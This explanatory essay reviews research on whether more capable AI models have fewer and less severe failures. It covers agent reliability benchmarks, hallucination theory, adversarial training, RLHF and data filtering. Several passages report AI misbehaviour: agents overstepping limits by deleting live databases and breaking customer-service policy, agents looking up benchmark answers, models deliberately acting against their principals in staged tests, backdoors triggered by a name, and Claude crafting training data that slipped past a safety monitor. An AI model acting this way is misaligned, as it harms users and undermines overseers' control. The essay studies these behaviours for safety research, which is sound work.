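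The study's score for consistency of outcomes is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. This formula corrects an earlier version that overestimated the variation between runs and gave zero to every task without a unanimous outcome, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's latest results. Older reports of the study therefore make agents look less consistent than they were.

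The researchers also found that agents could look up the answers to GAIA. A file they could access contained the correct answer, and some agents visited websites that host copies of the benchmark. The final version blocks these routes and adds newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All the new models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but their reliability improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

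Four of the 15 agents on the tracker show how the scores relate to one another:

| Tasks solved | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 2% |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 27.9% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 14% |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 33% |

Overall reliability is the average of the next three columns. From the bottom row to the top, accuracy more than quadruples while reliability rises by about a quarter, mostly because predictability improves. The weakest agent is about as consistent as the two above it because it fails many of the same tasks every time. Robustness has little room to improve because it is near its maximum in every row.

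The slow rise in reliability is thus partly due to how reliability is defined. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be separate from accuracy, so that an agent could solve few tasks and still count as reliable. This separation is useful for someone deciding which tasks to hand over. Failures can still fall sharply while reliability rises slowly, since an agent that solves three quarters of its tasks fails far less often than one that solves a sixth.

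Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Many models also remained sensitive to wording. They coped well when a tool returned an error but could fail when a customer phrased the same request differently. An agent that respects a rule in a test may therefore break it when the request is worded another way.

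### Newer agents break fewer rules

The trend is clearer on safety. In the customer-service tasks, the researchers checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, got amounts of money wrong, skipped identity checks, or let customers talk them out of company policy. The newest models had much lower violation rates, and the most capable model from each developer obeyed the rules most often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

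The tracker's scores also show that more capable agents broke rules about a third as often as less capable ones, but that their violations were only slightly less severe. The seven most accurate agents broke rules in about 4% of tasks on average, compared with 13% for the seven least accurate. On the study's severity scale from 0.25 to 1, violations averaged 0.40 for the more accurate group and 0.48 for the less accurate group. Without the single best agent, the more accurate group's average severity rises to 0.45.

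This is good evidence against the Hackaday comment if it means that no remedy lowers the rate of severe failures. It isn't conclusive, because most of the violations were not severe. The customer-service test had 26 tasks with five runs each, or 130 runs per model. Even if a model committed no severe violations in 130 runs, the rule of three would only put its rate below about 2.3%, assuming the runs were independent. For a failure that recurs whenever the same task comes up, the sample size is effectively 26, and the bound is about 11.5% of tasks.

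The grading adds to the uncertainty because GPT-4o, which is older than many of the models it judged, decided what counted as a violation and how severe it was. Errors in the benchmark can also make an agent appear to misbehave. When the researchers dropped 24 customer-service tasks with known errors, safety scores improved for almost every agent. The study included no attacks, so the lower violation rates apply only to ordinary customers.

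### Larger models and random errors

Rabanser and colleagues' finding that larger models are often less consistent agrees with part of the "hot mess" study by Hägele and colleagues, which separates consistent errors (bias) from random ones (variance). The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about how an AI system should behave in safety-related situations.

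The researchers compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on the general-knowledge questions. They grouped the questions by difficulty, which they measured by the length of the largest model's reasoning. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of the errors stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

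Accuracy improved with size in every group, and it improved fastest on the hardest questions. The finding is therefore about the mix of errors, whose total number fell as models grew. The mix is useful for choosing a remedy, because repeated runs can expose random errors, but the total matters more for judging whether a larger model is safer.

An experiment with small models suggests why randomness might persist. The researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it consistently. This is a toy problem, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens when an agent manages a database.

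Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The example also shows that a single inconsistent action can be as destructive as a consistent policy if nobody can undo it.

The main objection is that a model can match a benchmark's answers and still be unsafe. Bias is defined only relative to a correct answer, so the study relied mostly on answer keys and automatic tests of code. A model that gave the same harmful answer every time would get the lowest possible score for randomness, but it would be worse than one that gave that answer occasionally. Greater coherence in a larger model on some kind of question is therefore an improvement only if the model is also right more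 often.

The open-ended safety questions had no answer key, so the researchers measured only how much the answers to them differed in meaning. Two different answers can both be safe, which is why Graham and colleagues objected to treating varied answers as faults. Hägele and colleagues say that their method limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals. The study can help predict what kind of failure to expect from a larger model on a hard task, but not how harmful that failure will be.

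### Are the errors that remain more severe?

A model could make fewer errors and still become more dangerous if the remaining errors were much worse. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) argues that something like this happens in open models. The study tested 21 of them on 10,000 factual questions in subjects such as law, biology and finance. LLM judges scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A score of 1 means a wrong detail in an essentially correct answer, 2 a wrong claim that readers would rely on, 3 an answer built around a wrong central claim, and 4 a largely invented answer, for example about a court case that never took place.

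To summarise how quickly errors thin out as they become more severe, Wang uses a formula that seismologists apply to earthquakes. If $N(\geq m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, then

$$\log_{10} N(\geq m) = a - bm$$

The slope $b$ shows how steeply the count falls. With $b = 1$, the count falls tenfold for each extra point of severity. A smaller $b$ means severe errors make up a larger share of the errors in the range where the line applies.

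Among the 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, larger ones tended to have a smaller $b$. The rank correlation between size and $b$ was −0.56 with the LLM judges' scores and −0.86 with human-validated scores, which were available for 11 of these models. Wang interprets this to mean that larger models make fewer small errors, but that a higher share of their errors are catastrophic fabrications. Human raters classified the errors in a sample of 519 answers. Fabrications made up 29.2% of errors by models with at least 24 billion parameters, compared with 21.6% across all sizes. They accounted for 39% of the most severe errors and none of the least severe.

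The slope result depends on where the line starts, which is a serious problem. Wang normally uses a procedure that chooses the starting severity separately for each model. If the line starts at 0.5 for every model, the correlation changes from −0.56 to +0.79, which would mean that severe errors thin out faster in larger models. Wang replies that the two results describe different parts of the distribution, its upper end and its bulk. But the −0.56 correlation also shrinks to −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance, when the analysis adjusts for the models' overall error rates.

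The study's most prominent comparison shows how misleading the slope can be. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions, but $b$ was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. That makes DeepSeek look far more prone to severe errors. Yet Wang's own counts, per million questions, are as follows:

| Severity of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
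| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek did not make noticeably more severe errors than Ministral at any level. In the full results, DeepSeek's line starts at a severity of 0.5 and Ministral's at 2.5, so the two slopes cover different ranges of the scale.

The same counts suggest that severe errors become rarer as models grow. Dense models with 3 to 4 billion parameters made about 14,000 to 63,000 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions, while those with 14 billion or more made 3,500 to 7,600. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the rate fell from 62,742 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 8,509 at 12 billion and 5,801 at 27 billion.

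Part of this fall may come from the scoring. Many answers by the smallest models had only one working judge, while most other answers had two. An average of two scores is above zero if either judge finds a fault, but it reaches 3 only if both find a serious one. Averaging two scores therefore records more minor errors and fewer severe ones than using a single score. This could explain the odd result that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model made minor errors (below 1.5) on 46% of questions and the 4-billion-parameter model on only 5%.

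The comparison between the two larger Gemma models is probably fairer, because their overall error rates were almost identical. But with about 4,000 questions per model, their severe error rates correspond to roughly 34 errors for the 12-billion-parameter model and 23 for the 27-billion one, a difference that could be due to chance. The absolute numbers are also too high. In a pilot check of 100 answers, the LLM judges labelled answers severe about five times as often as a human rater did.

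The study supports only the modest conclusion that two models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to severity. It does not show that larger models make more severe errors per question, and its counts lean towards fewer. It covers open models with 3 to 37 billion active parameters (those in use for any one token), so it is not direct evidence about the strongest commercial models. The severe errors it counts are false statements, and the harm they do depends on where they are used, since some that would do great harm in a legal filing would do none in a pub quiz.

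### What longer reasoning adds

Besides building a larger model, developers can let a model work longer on each answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and operators can often set how much reasoning they do. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning models, although here too reliability rose less than accuracy.

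How much extra reasoning helps depends on where the errors come from. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text and symbols. This is probably because a model that has misread a picture then reasons carefully from wrong information. More reasoning may likewise do little to help an agent that works by looking at a screen and misreads a button.

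When Hägele and colleagues gave a model a larger reasoning budget, its errors became slightly more consistent. This effect was much weaker than the opposite one described earlier, in which a model's errors are more random when it happens to reason for longer than usual. Those longer attempts are about as accurate as the shorter ones, so an operator can't isolate the right answers by discarding them.

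There is little evidence on whether reasoning makes the worst errors milder. Wang excluded models that specialise in reasoning because a limit of 500 tokens per answer cut their reasoning short. Rabanser and colleagues measured how severe failures were in agents that reason, but they compared finished products that differ in more than reasoning. A proper test would run one model at several reasoning settings, on enough tasks to count severe failures separately. Based on the calculations in the previous section, this would probably take a very large number of runs.

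### Longer tasks give more chances to fail

More capable agents also get longer tasks. If each action carries an independent chance $q$ of a catastrophic mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in $n$ actions is

$$1-(1-q)^n \approx nq \quad \text{when } nq \text{ is small}$$

If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a task with 20 actions ends in catastrophe about once in 5,000 attempts, and a task with 2,000 actions about once in 50. A new model that makes catastrophic mistakes a tenth as often per action, but takes on tasks with ten times as many actions, is no safer per task than the old one.

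Agents' ordinary success rates also fall as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, compared agents' success with the time skilled people needed for the same work. The models of early 2025 completed nearly all tasks that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. Agents can now do much longer tasks, so these times are out of date. A more lasting lesson is that requiring higher reliability limits a model to much shorter tasks. The tasks on which a model succeeded 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those on which it succeeded half the time.

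A simple model shows where this leads. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and that it completes half of all tasks of length $h$. Its success rate on tasks of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

For an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks, the formula gives these limits:

| Required success rate | Longest suitable task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
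| 80% | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds |
| 99.999% | 0.4 seconds |

The lower rows are illustrative rather than measured. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, and the 2025 results fell more steeply between 50% and 80% than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out an agent's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. But doubling $h$ only doubles every length in the table, so an agent that can do a full day's work half the time may still be very far from doing an hour's work with the reliability of a computer server.

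Most of these failures would not be catastrophic. An agent that gives up after six hours wastes time and money but may do no other harm. The operator of a live system needs to know how often a long task ends in severe damage, which success rates don't measure.

The available data on long tasks measure consistency rather than the severity of failures. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more random as agents take more actions, but Rabanser and colleagues found a more mixed result across GAIA's three difficulty levels. Some agents became less consistent on harder tasks, while others became more consistent, perhaps because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On harder tasks, the amount of work most models did also became less predictable, and their confidence became a slightly worse guide to whether they had succeeded.

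Benchmarks also hold constant what people let a model do, which changes in practice. The agents that deleted the Replit and PocketOS databases were capable enough that their users let them work on live systems. A weaker model might have made more mistakes per action, but fewer people would have given it that access. A new model can therefore do better than the old one on every fixed test and still cause worse accidents if its users respond by giving it longer tasks and more control.

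## Can better training data and objectives remove failures at the source?

A larger model trained the same way keeps whatever faults the training produces. Developers can try to fix those faults directly by changing which answers training rewards, adding examples of past failures, or leaving out dangerous text.

### Why models invent facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The failure is systematic because the model has no correct date to give, but the wrong date changes from run to run. Comparing runs can therefore expose this kind of failure, but not one in which the model repeats the same wrong answer.

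Kalai and colleagues trace such inventions to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. They argue that a model that wrote only true statements could also judge whether a given statement is true, because it would give true statements a higher probability than false ones. So if judging whether statements are true is hard, writing only true statements must also be hard.

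To make this exact, let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The judging test mixes statements from the training text with random errors in equal parts, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of errors in what the model writes then satisfies

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

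Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements it would accept and how often the training text contains them. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the text better. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is also small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. If nothing in the training text distinguishes the right date from the wrong ones, judging is close to a coin toss, and the bound on the error rate approaches 100%. For spelling, which follows learnable patterns, judging is easy and the bound allows an error rate near zero.

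A second result puts a number on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once are a sign of others that don't appear at all, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species only once can expect to have missed many more. Asked about a person missing from the text, a calibrated model states a date about as often as the text does for such people, but it has to guess which date. With $s$ for the share of facts that appear once and $N$ for the number of training examples, the bound for birthdays is

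$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

For $s = 0.2$, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, this gives an error rate of at least 18%.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so fact-checking the text would remove misconceptions that the model copies, but not these inventions. The proof also assumes that the facts are arbitrary and that the model is calibrated. A model that is not calibrated can avoid inventing facts. For example, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never invent one. It would be badly calibrated, because it would say this far more often than its training text does, so $\delta$ would be large and the bound would no longer imply any errors. A more useful program could answer from a database and a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else.

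The title of an earlier paper with a simpler form of the bound, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is therefore easy to misread. The "must" applies to models that fit their training text closely, and developers change models a good deal after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues say that invented facts are inevitable only for models without this further training, so their theorem does not prove that finished products cannot stop inventing facts.

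Other false answers come from how text is split before the model receives it. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. Counting letters follows a simple rule, but the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model can avoid this kind of error without refusing to answer.

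### Grading that rewards guesses

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. An agent that stops because it is unsure scores no higher than one that submits a faulty repair.

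They propose that each question state how confident the model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points. Requiring 99.999% confidence would raise the penalty to 99,999 points, and a model would have to decline to answer nearly every question. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty should ideally match the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on who is using the model and for what.

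The incentive is real, but it's unclear how many invented facts it explains, because the argument is based on scoring rules and not on a comparison of models trained under different ones. The remedy also depends on the model's confidence being accurate, and Rabanser and colleagues found only partial progress on that. A model that assigns full confidence to a false claim will state it whatever the penalty. Better grading should make invented facts rarer, and a penalty that grew with the harm could reduce the severe ones first, but grading can't rule out invented facts in a model that still answers difficult questions.

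### Redwood's attempt to eliminate one failure

In adversarial training, testers look for inputs on which a model fails, add them to the training set with the correct answers, retrain the model, and attack it again. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to use this method to drive one kind of failure as close to zero as possible. The failure was a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Redwood's system read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth without introducing an injury to any character.

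One model wrote possible continuations, and a second, the classifier, scored how likely each was to contain an injury. The system discarded any continuation that scored above a threshold. The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, mostly from fan fiction, then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote passages containing injuries that the classifier missed. Next, another language model paraphrased those passages. Finally, contractors used a tool that marked the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

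The classifier could be extremely cautious because the system could try another continuation whenever one was rejected. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.2%, which made the classifier reject roughly a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Human raters still found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
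| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Without the classifier, about 1 in 41 excerpts in the random test contained an injury, compared with about 1 in 36,000 of those the classifier accepted. To the extent that an injury in a story can stand in for a severe failure, this counts against the claim that no remedy lowers the rate of such failures. But the cautious threshold had produced the entire reduction before adversarial training began.

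Adversarial training about doubled the time that deliberate attacks took. Most attacks that had worked on earlier classifiers failed against the final one, and most that fooled the final one also fooled the earlier ones, so retraining had evidently closed some gaps without opening many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder, though only one researcher judged this, from ten examples per classifier. Among these, the worst example that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final one only implied that someone's father had died.

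Four months later, Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, gave a much more cautious assessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text in which someone was injured, and it had fallen well short. He wrote that adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate, though each classifier had only two or three misses, too few for the test to have detected even a halving. The training had not eliminated the worst failures either. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and constructed a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

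Ziegler's explanations for the shortfall are more useful than the result. The researchers told contractors to write injuries that scored as low as possible, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the gruesome ones. The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. The model was also small and did not learn even its training examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted attacks set aside for checking.

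He thought better execution might have changed the project's outcome, so he did not regard it as proof that adversarial training can't work. He also argued that the task was unsuitable, because a classifier can miss an injury by misunderstanding a sentence, and good intent would not prevent that. The catastrophes he worried about most, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in, require skill. A model could avoid them by not using that skill, so the right training might prevent them more easily than it prevents misunderstandings. The distinction is helpful, but an agent may need only ordinary skill to delete a database by mistake if it misunderstands what it is deleting.

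### Do larger models learn more from their failures?

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested whether larger models resist attacks better (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*). The study used two families of open models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In most tasks, the model sorted texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. In the main attacks, a search program chose a short string of tokens to add to the text so that the model would change a correct answer to a wrong one.

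Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing word lengths, size made no difference. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of the work, reported that chance differences between training runs could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

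Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but more computing power overall. Needing fewer rounds is an advantage when examples of failure are scarce, as examples of real catastrophes are likely to be.

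The improvement carried over only partly to attacks the models had not trained on. When the attackers moved their string from the end of the text to nine tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted a string placed at the beginning. Ziegler had similarly suspected that a model may learn what a particular attack looks like instead of learning to do the task under any attack.

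Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing power attack and defence require. At every model size they tested, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, defence would eventually require less computing power than attack. But this extrapolates from small models, tested mostly on sorting texts. The comparison also counted the defender as successful when 2% of attacks still worked, which is too many if the aim is to prevent a disaster.

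### What newer training methods achieve

Later research has tried to correct broader behaviors. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception, obeying jailbreaks, making claims a source doesn't support, and hiding uncertainty. The agents tested their methods on small open models and kept the methods that scored best. For each failure, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

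Variety mattered here as well. The jailbreak tests used three different styles of attack, and methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise.

According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026), the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. A model that originally failed 40% of a test would still fail 1.6% of it if 96% of the gap were closed, and almost 30% if only 26% were. In a separate trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent's method closed 65% of the gap in an audit designed to provoke all ten failures. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full training process, closed 72%.

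These improvements on fairly recent models show that better training helps. But the audits deliberately provoke misbehaviour, so they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use, and the scores don't separate severe failures from mild ones. Anthropic adds that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that the researchers did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks.

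Anthropic had found that its models sometimes showed agentic misalignment, meaning that they deliberately acted against the people they worked for in staged scenarios. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced the measured rate to zero. Since giving advice is quite different from acting in those scenarios, the model had apparently learned something more general than how to pass the test. The true rate could still be above zero, because a limited number of runs can only put an upper bound on it, and the result applies only to scenarios like the tested ones. It provides little evidence about how often an agent does harm by mistake.

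### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also remove material from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats.

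Unlike teaching a model to refuse, data filtering can protect against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never acquired. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied by a prompt or a search tool. Developers also have to filter the data before an expensive training run. Anthropic's *Beyond Data Filtering* describes an alternative that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a subset of a model's parameters so that developers can remove it after training.

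Both approaches suit harms that depend on rare knowledge. They can't prevent deletions like those at Replit and PocketOS, because an agent that manages databases has to know how to delete things. The same command can be routine maintenance on a test system and a disaster on a live one, so filtering out text can't remove the danger. Filtering also can't prevent invented facts, which Kalai and colleagues show can arise even when the training data is free of errors.

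### Data that looks harmless

Filtering also assumes that someone can recognise harmful training data by looking at it, which is sometimes easy. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. The flawed data affected the models' general behaviour, but a security check could at least have found the insecure code.

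Other training data can pass on harmful traits that a reader cannot detect. In research from Anthropic's fellowship programme, a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass from one model to another in the same way. The effect occurs only when both models share a base model, so it is mainly a risk for developers who train new models on the outputs of related ones.

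In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested data screening by asking Claude to write training examples that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The result shows that training data can pass screening and still misalign a model, and the successful examples can help developers improve the monitor. It doesn't measure how likely such data is to get into a commercial model, because the test deliberately favoured Claude and the monitor is only one of several defences at Anthropic.

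Even judging each example perfectly might not be enough, because an example's effect can depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, hidden rules that make a model behave in a certain way only when its input contains a particular trigger. One demonstration used a harmless behaviour, answering in German whenever the prompt contained a certain name. A model trained only on the poisoned examples never did this. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none without it.

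Clarke and colleagues suggest that adding clean data, which would normally dilute the poison, instead helped the model learn by contrast that the behaviour belongs to the trigger and not to the task in general. The same effect appeared, though less strongly, with a harmful behaviour. Misaligned answers with the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed at about 4.5%, close to that of the untrained model. A developer who tested the suspicious data alone, or the finished model without the trigger, would have noticed little.

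The experiments used small models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves, so they don't show how common the problem is. But a backdoor is more like the hash in the Hackaday comment than an ordinary jailbreak is. Its trigger can be an arbitrary name unrelated to the harm, and someone searching for that name may have no near misses to guide them.

Such a fault might also arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. Clarke and colleagues warn that if one of those models has an unwanted trait, its specialty could act as the trigger and the other models' outputs as the clean data. The new model would then show the trait only in that specialty, and tests in every other field would miss it.

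## Does training on feedback eliminate the worst outputs or only make them rarer?

Developers can't write out the right answer to every question a model will receive, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train a model after pretraining. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

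The model first writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and human raters choose the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, fitted so that the gap between two scores matches the chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))\big)}$$

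In the last stage, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour, because otherwise it would tend to produce strange text that happens to score well.

The scores reflect how reliably raters prefer one answer to another, not how much harm the worse answer would do. If raters prefer a good answer to a rude one 99% of the time, the two scores differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. If they also prefer the good answer to advice that could kill someone 99% of the time, perhaps because they misclick once in a hundred times, the difference is the same. Developers can ask raters to grade severity, or train a separate score for harm, but simple comparisons do little to make training remove the deadly advice first.

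Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI as the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares answers using a written set of principles called a constitution. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that this can supply more feedback and cover harder tasks, and that it has worked even when the judge and the model being trained started out identical. But such a judge may also miss the same mistakes as the model it judges. OpenAI's deliberative alignment relies more directly on a written specification. The model learns to reason about the specification before it answers, and a grader with access to the specification scores the result.

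### What the best possible training would achieve

Whoever supplies the scores, the training has roughly the same aim. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ the probability after training. The training tries to maximise

$$E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

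KL measures how far the trained model has drifted, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. The best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so no other $\pi$ does better than $\pi^*$.

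As in the sampling formula, the exponential is never zero, so no output that the starting model can produce reaches probability zero. Suppose a bad output has a probability of $10^{-4}$ before training and a reward $5\beta$ below that of every other answer. Its new probability is about

$$10^{-4} \times e^{-5} \approx 7\times10^{-7}$$

The output is now about 150 times rarer. If a billion prompts a day each carried this risk, failures would fall from 100,000 a day to about 700.

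If raters can't see that the output is bad, it gets the same reward as the others and its probability stays at $10^{-4}$. Raters could easily miss a security hole in a long program or a wrong dose in a well-written answer. If raters slightly prefer the bad output, so that its reward is $\beta$ higher than the rest, training makes it 2.7 times more likely.

A failure probability above zero is not by itself a strong argument against RLHF, because developers can reduce that probability enormously by choosing a small $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 4.6 in the earlier example equals $46\beta$, and $e^{-46}$ is about $10^{-20}$. Nobody would ever see a failure that rare. But a small $\beta$ amplifies the reward model's mistakes just as strongly. If the reward model scores a harmful answer one point too high, the optimum makes that answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others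 than a correct score would. In practice, training also stops well short of the optimum because it uses a limited number of samples.

### Failures too rare to correct

During training, the reward model can score only the answers that the language model writes. An output with a probability of $10^{-7}$ has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million training samples, so the reward model will probably never score it. An output ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples to appear, on average, so feedback corrects rare failures more slowly than common ones. The same is true of a failure that occurs every time the model receives a certain kind of prompt, if only one prompt in ten million is of that kind.

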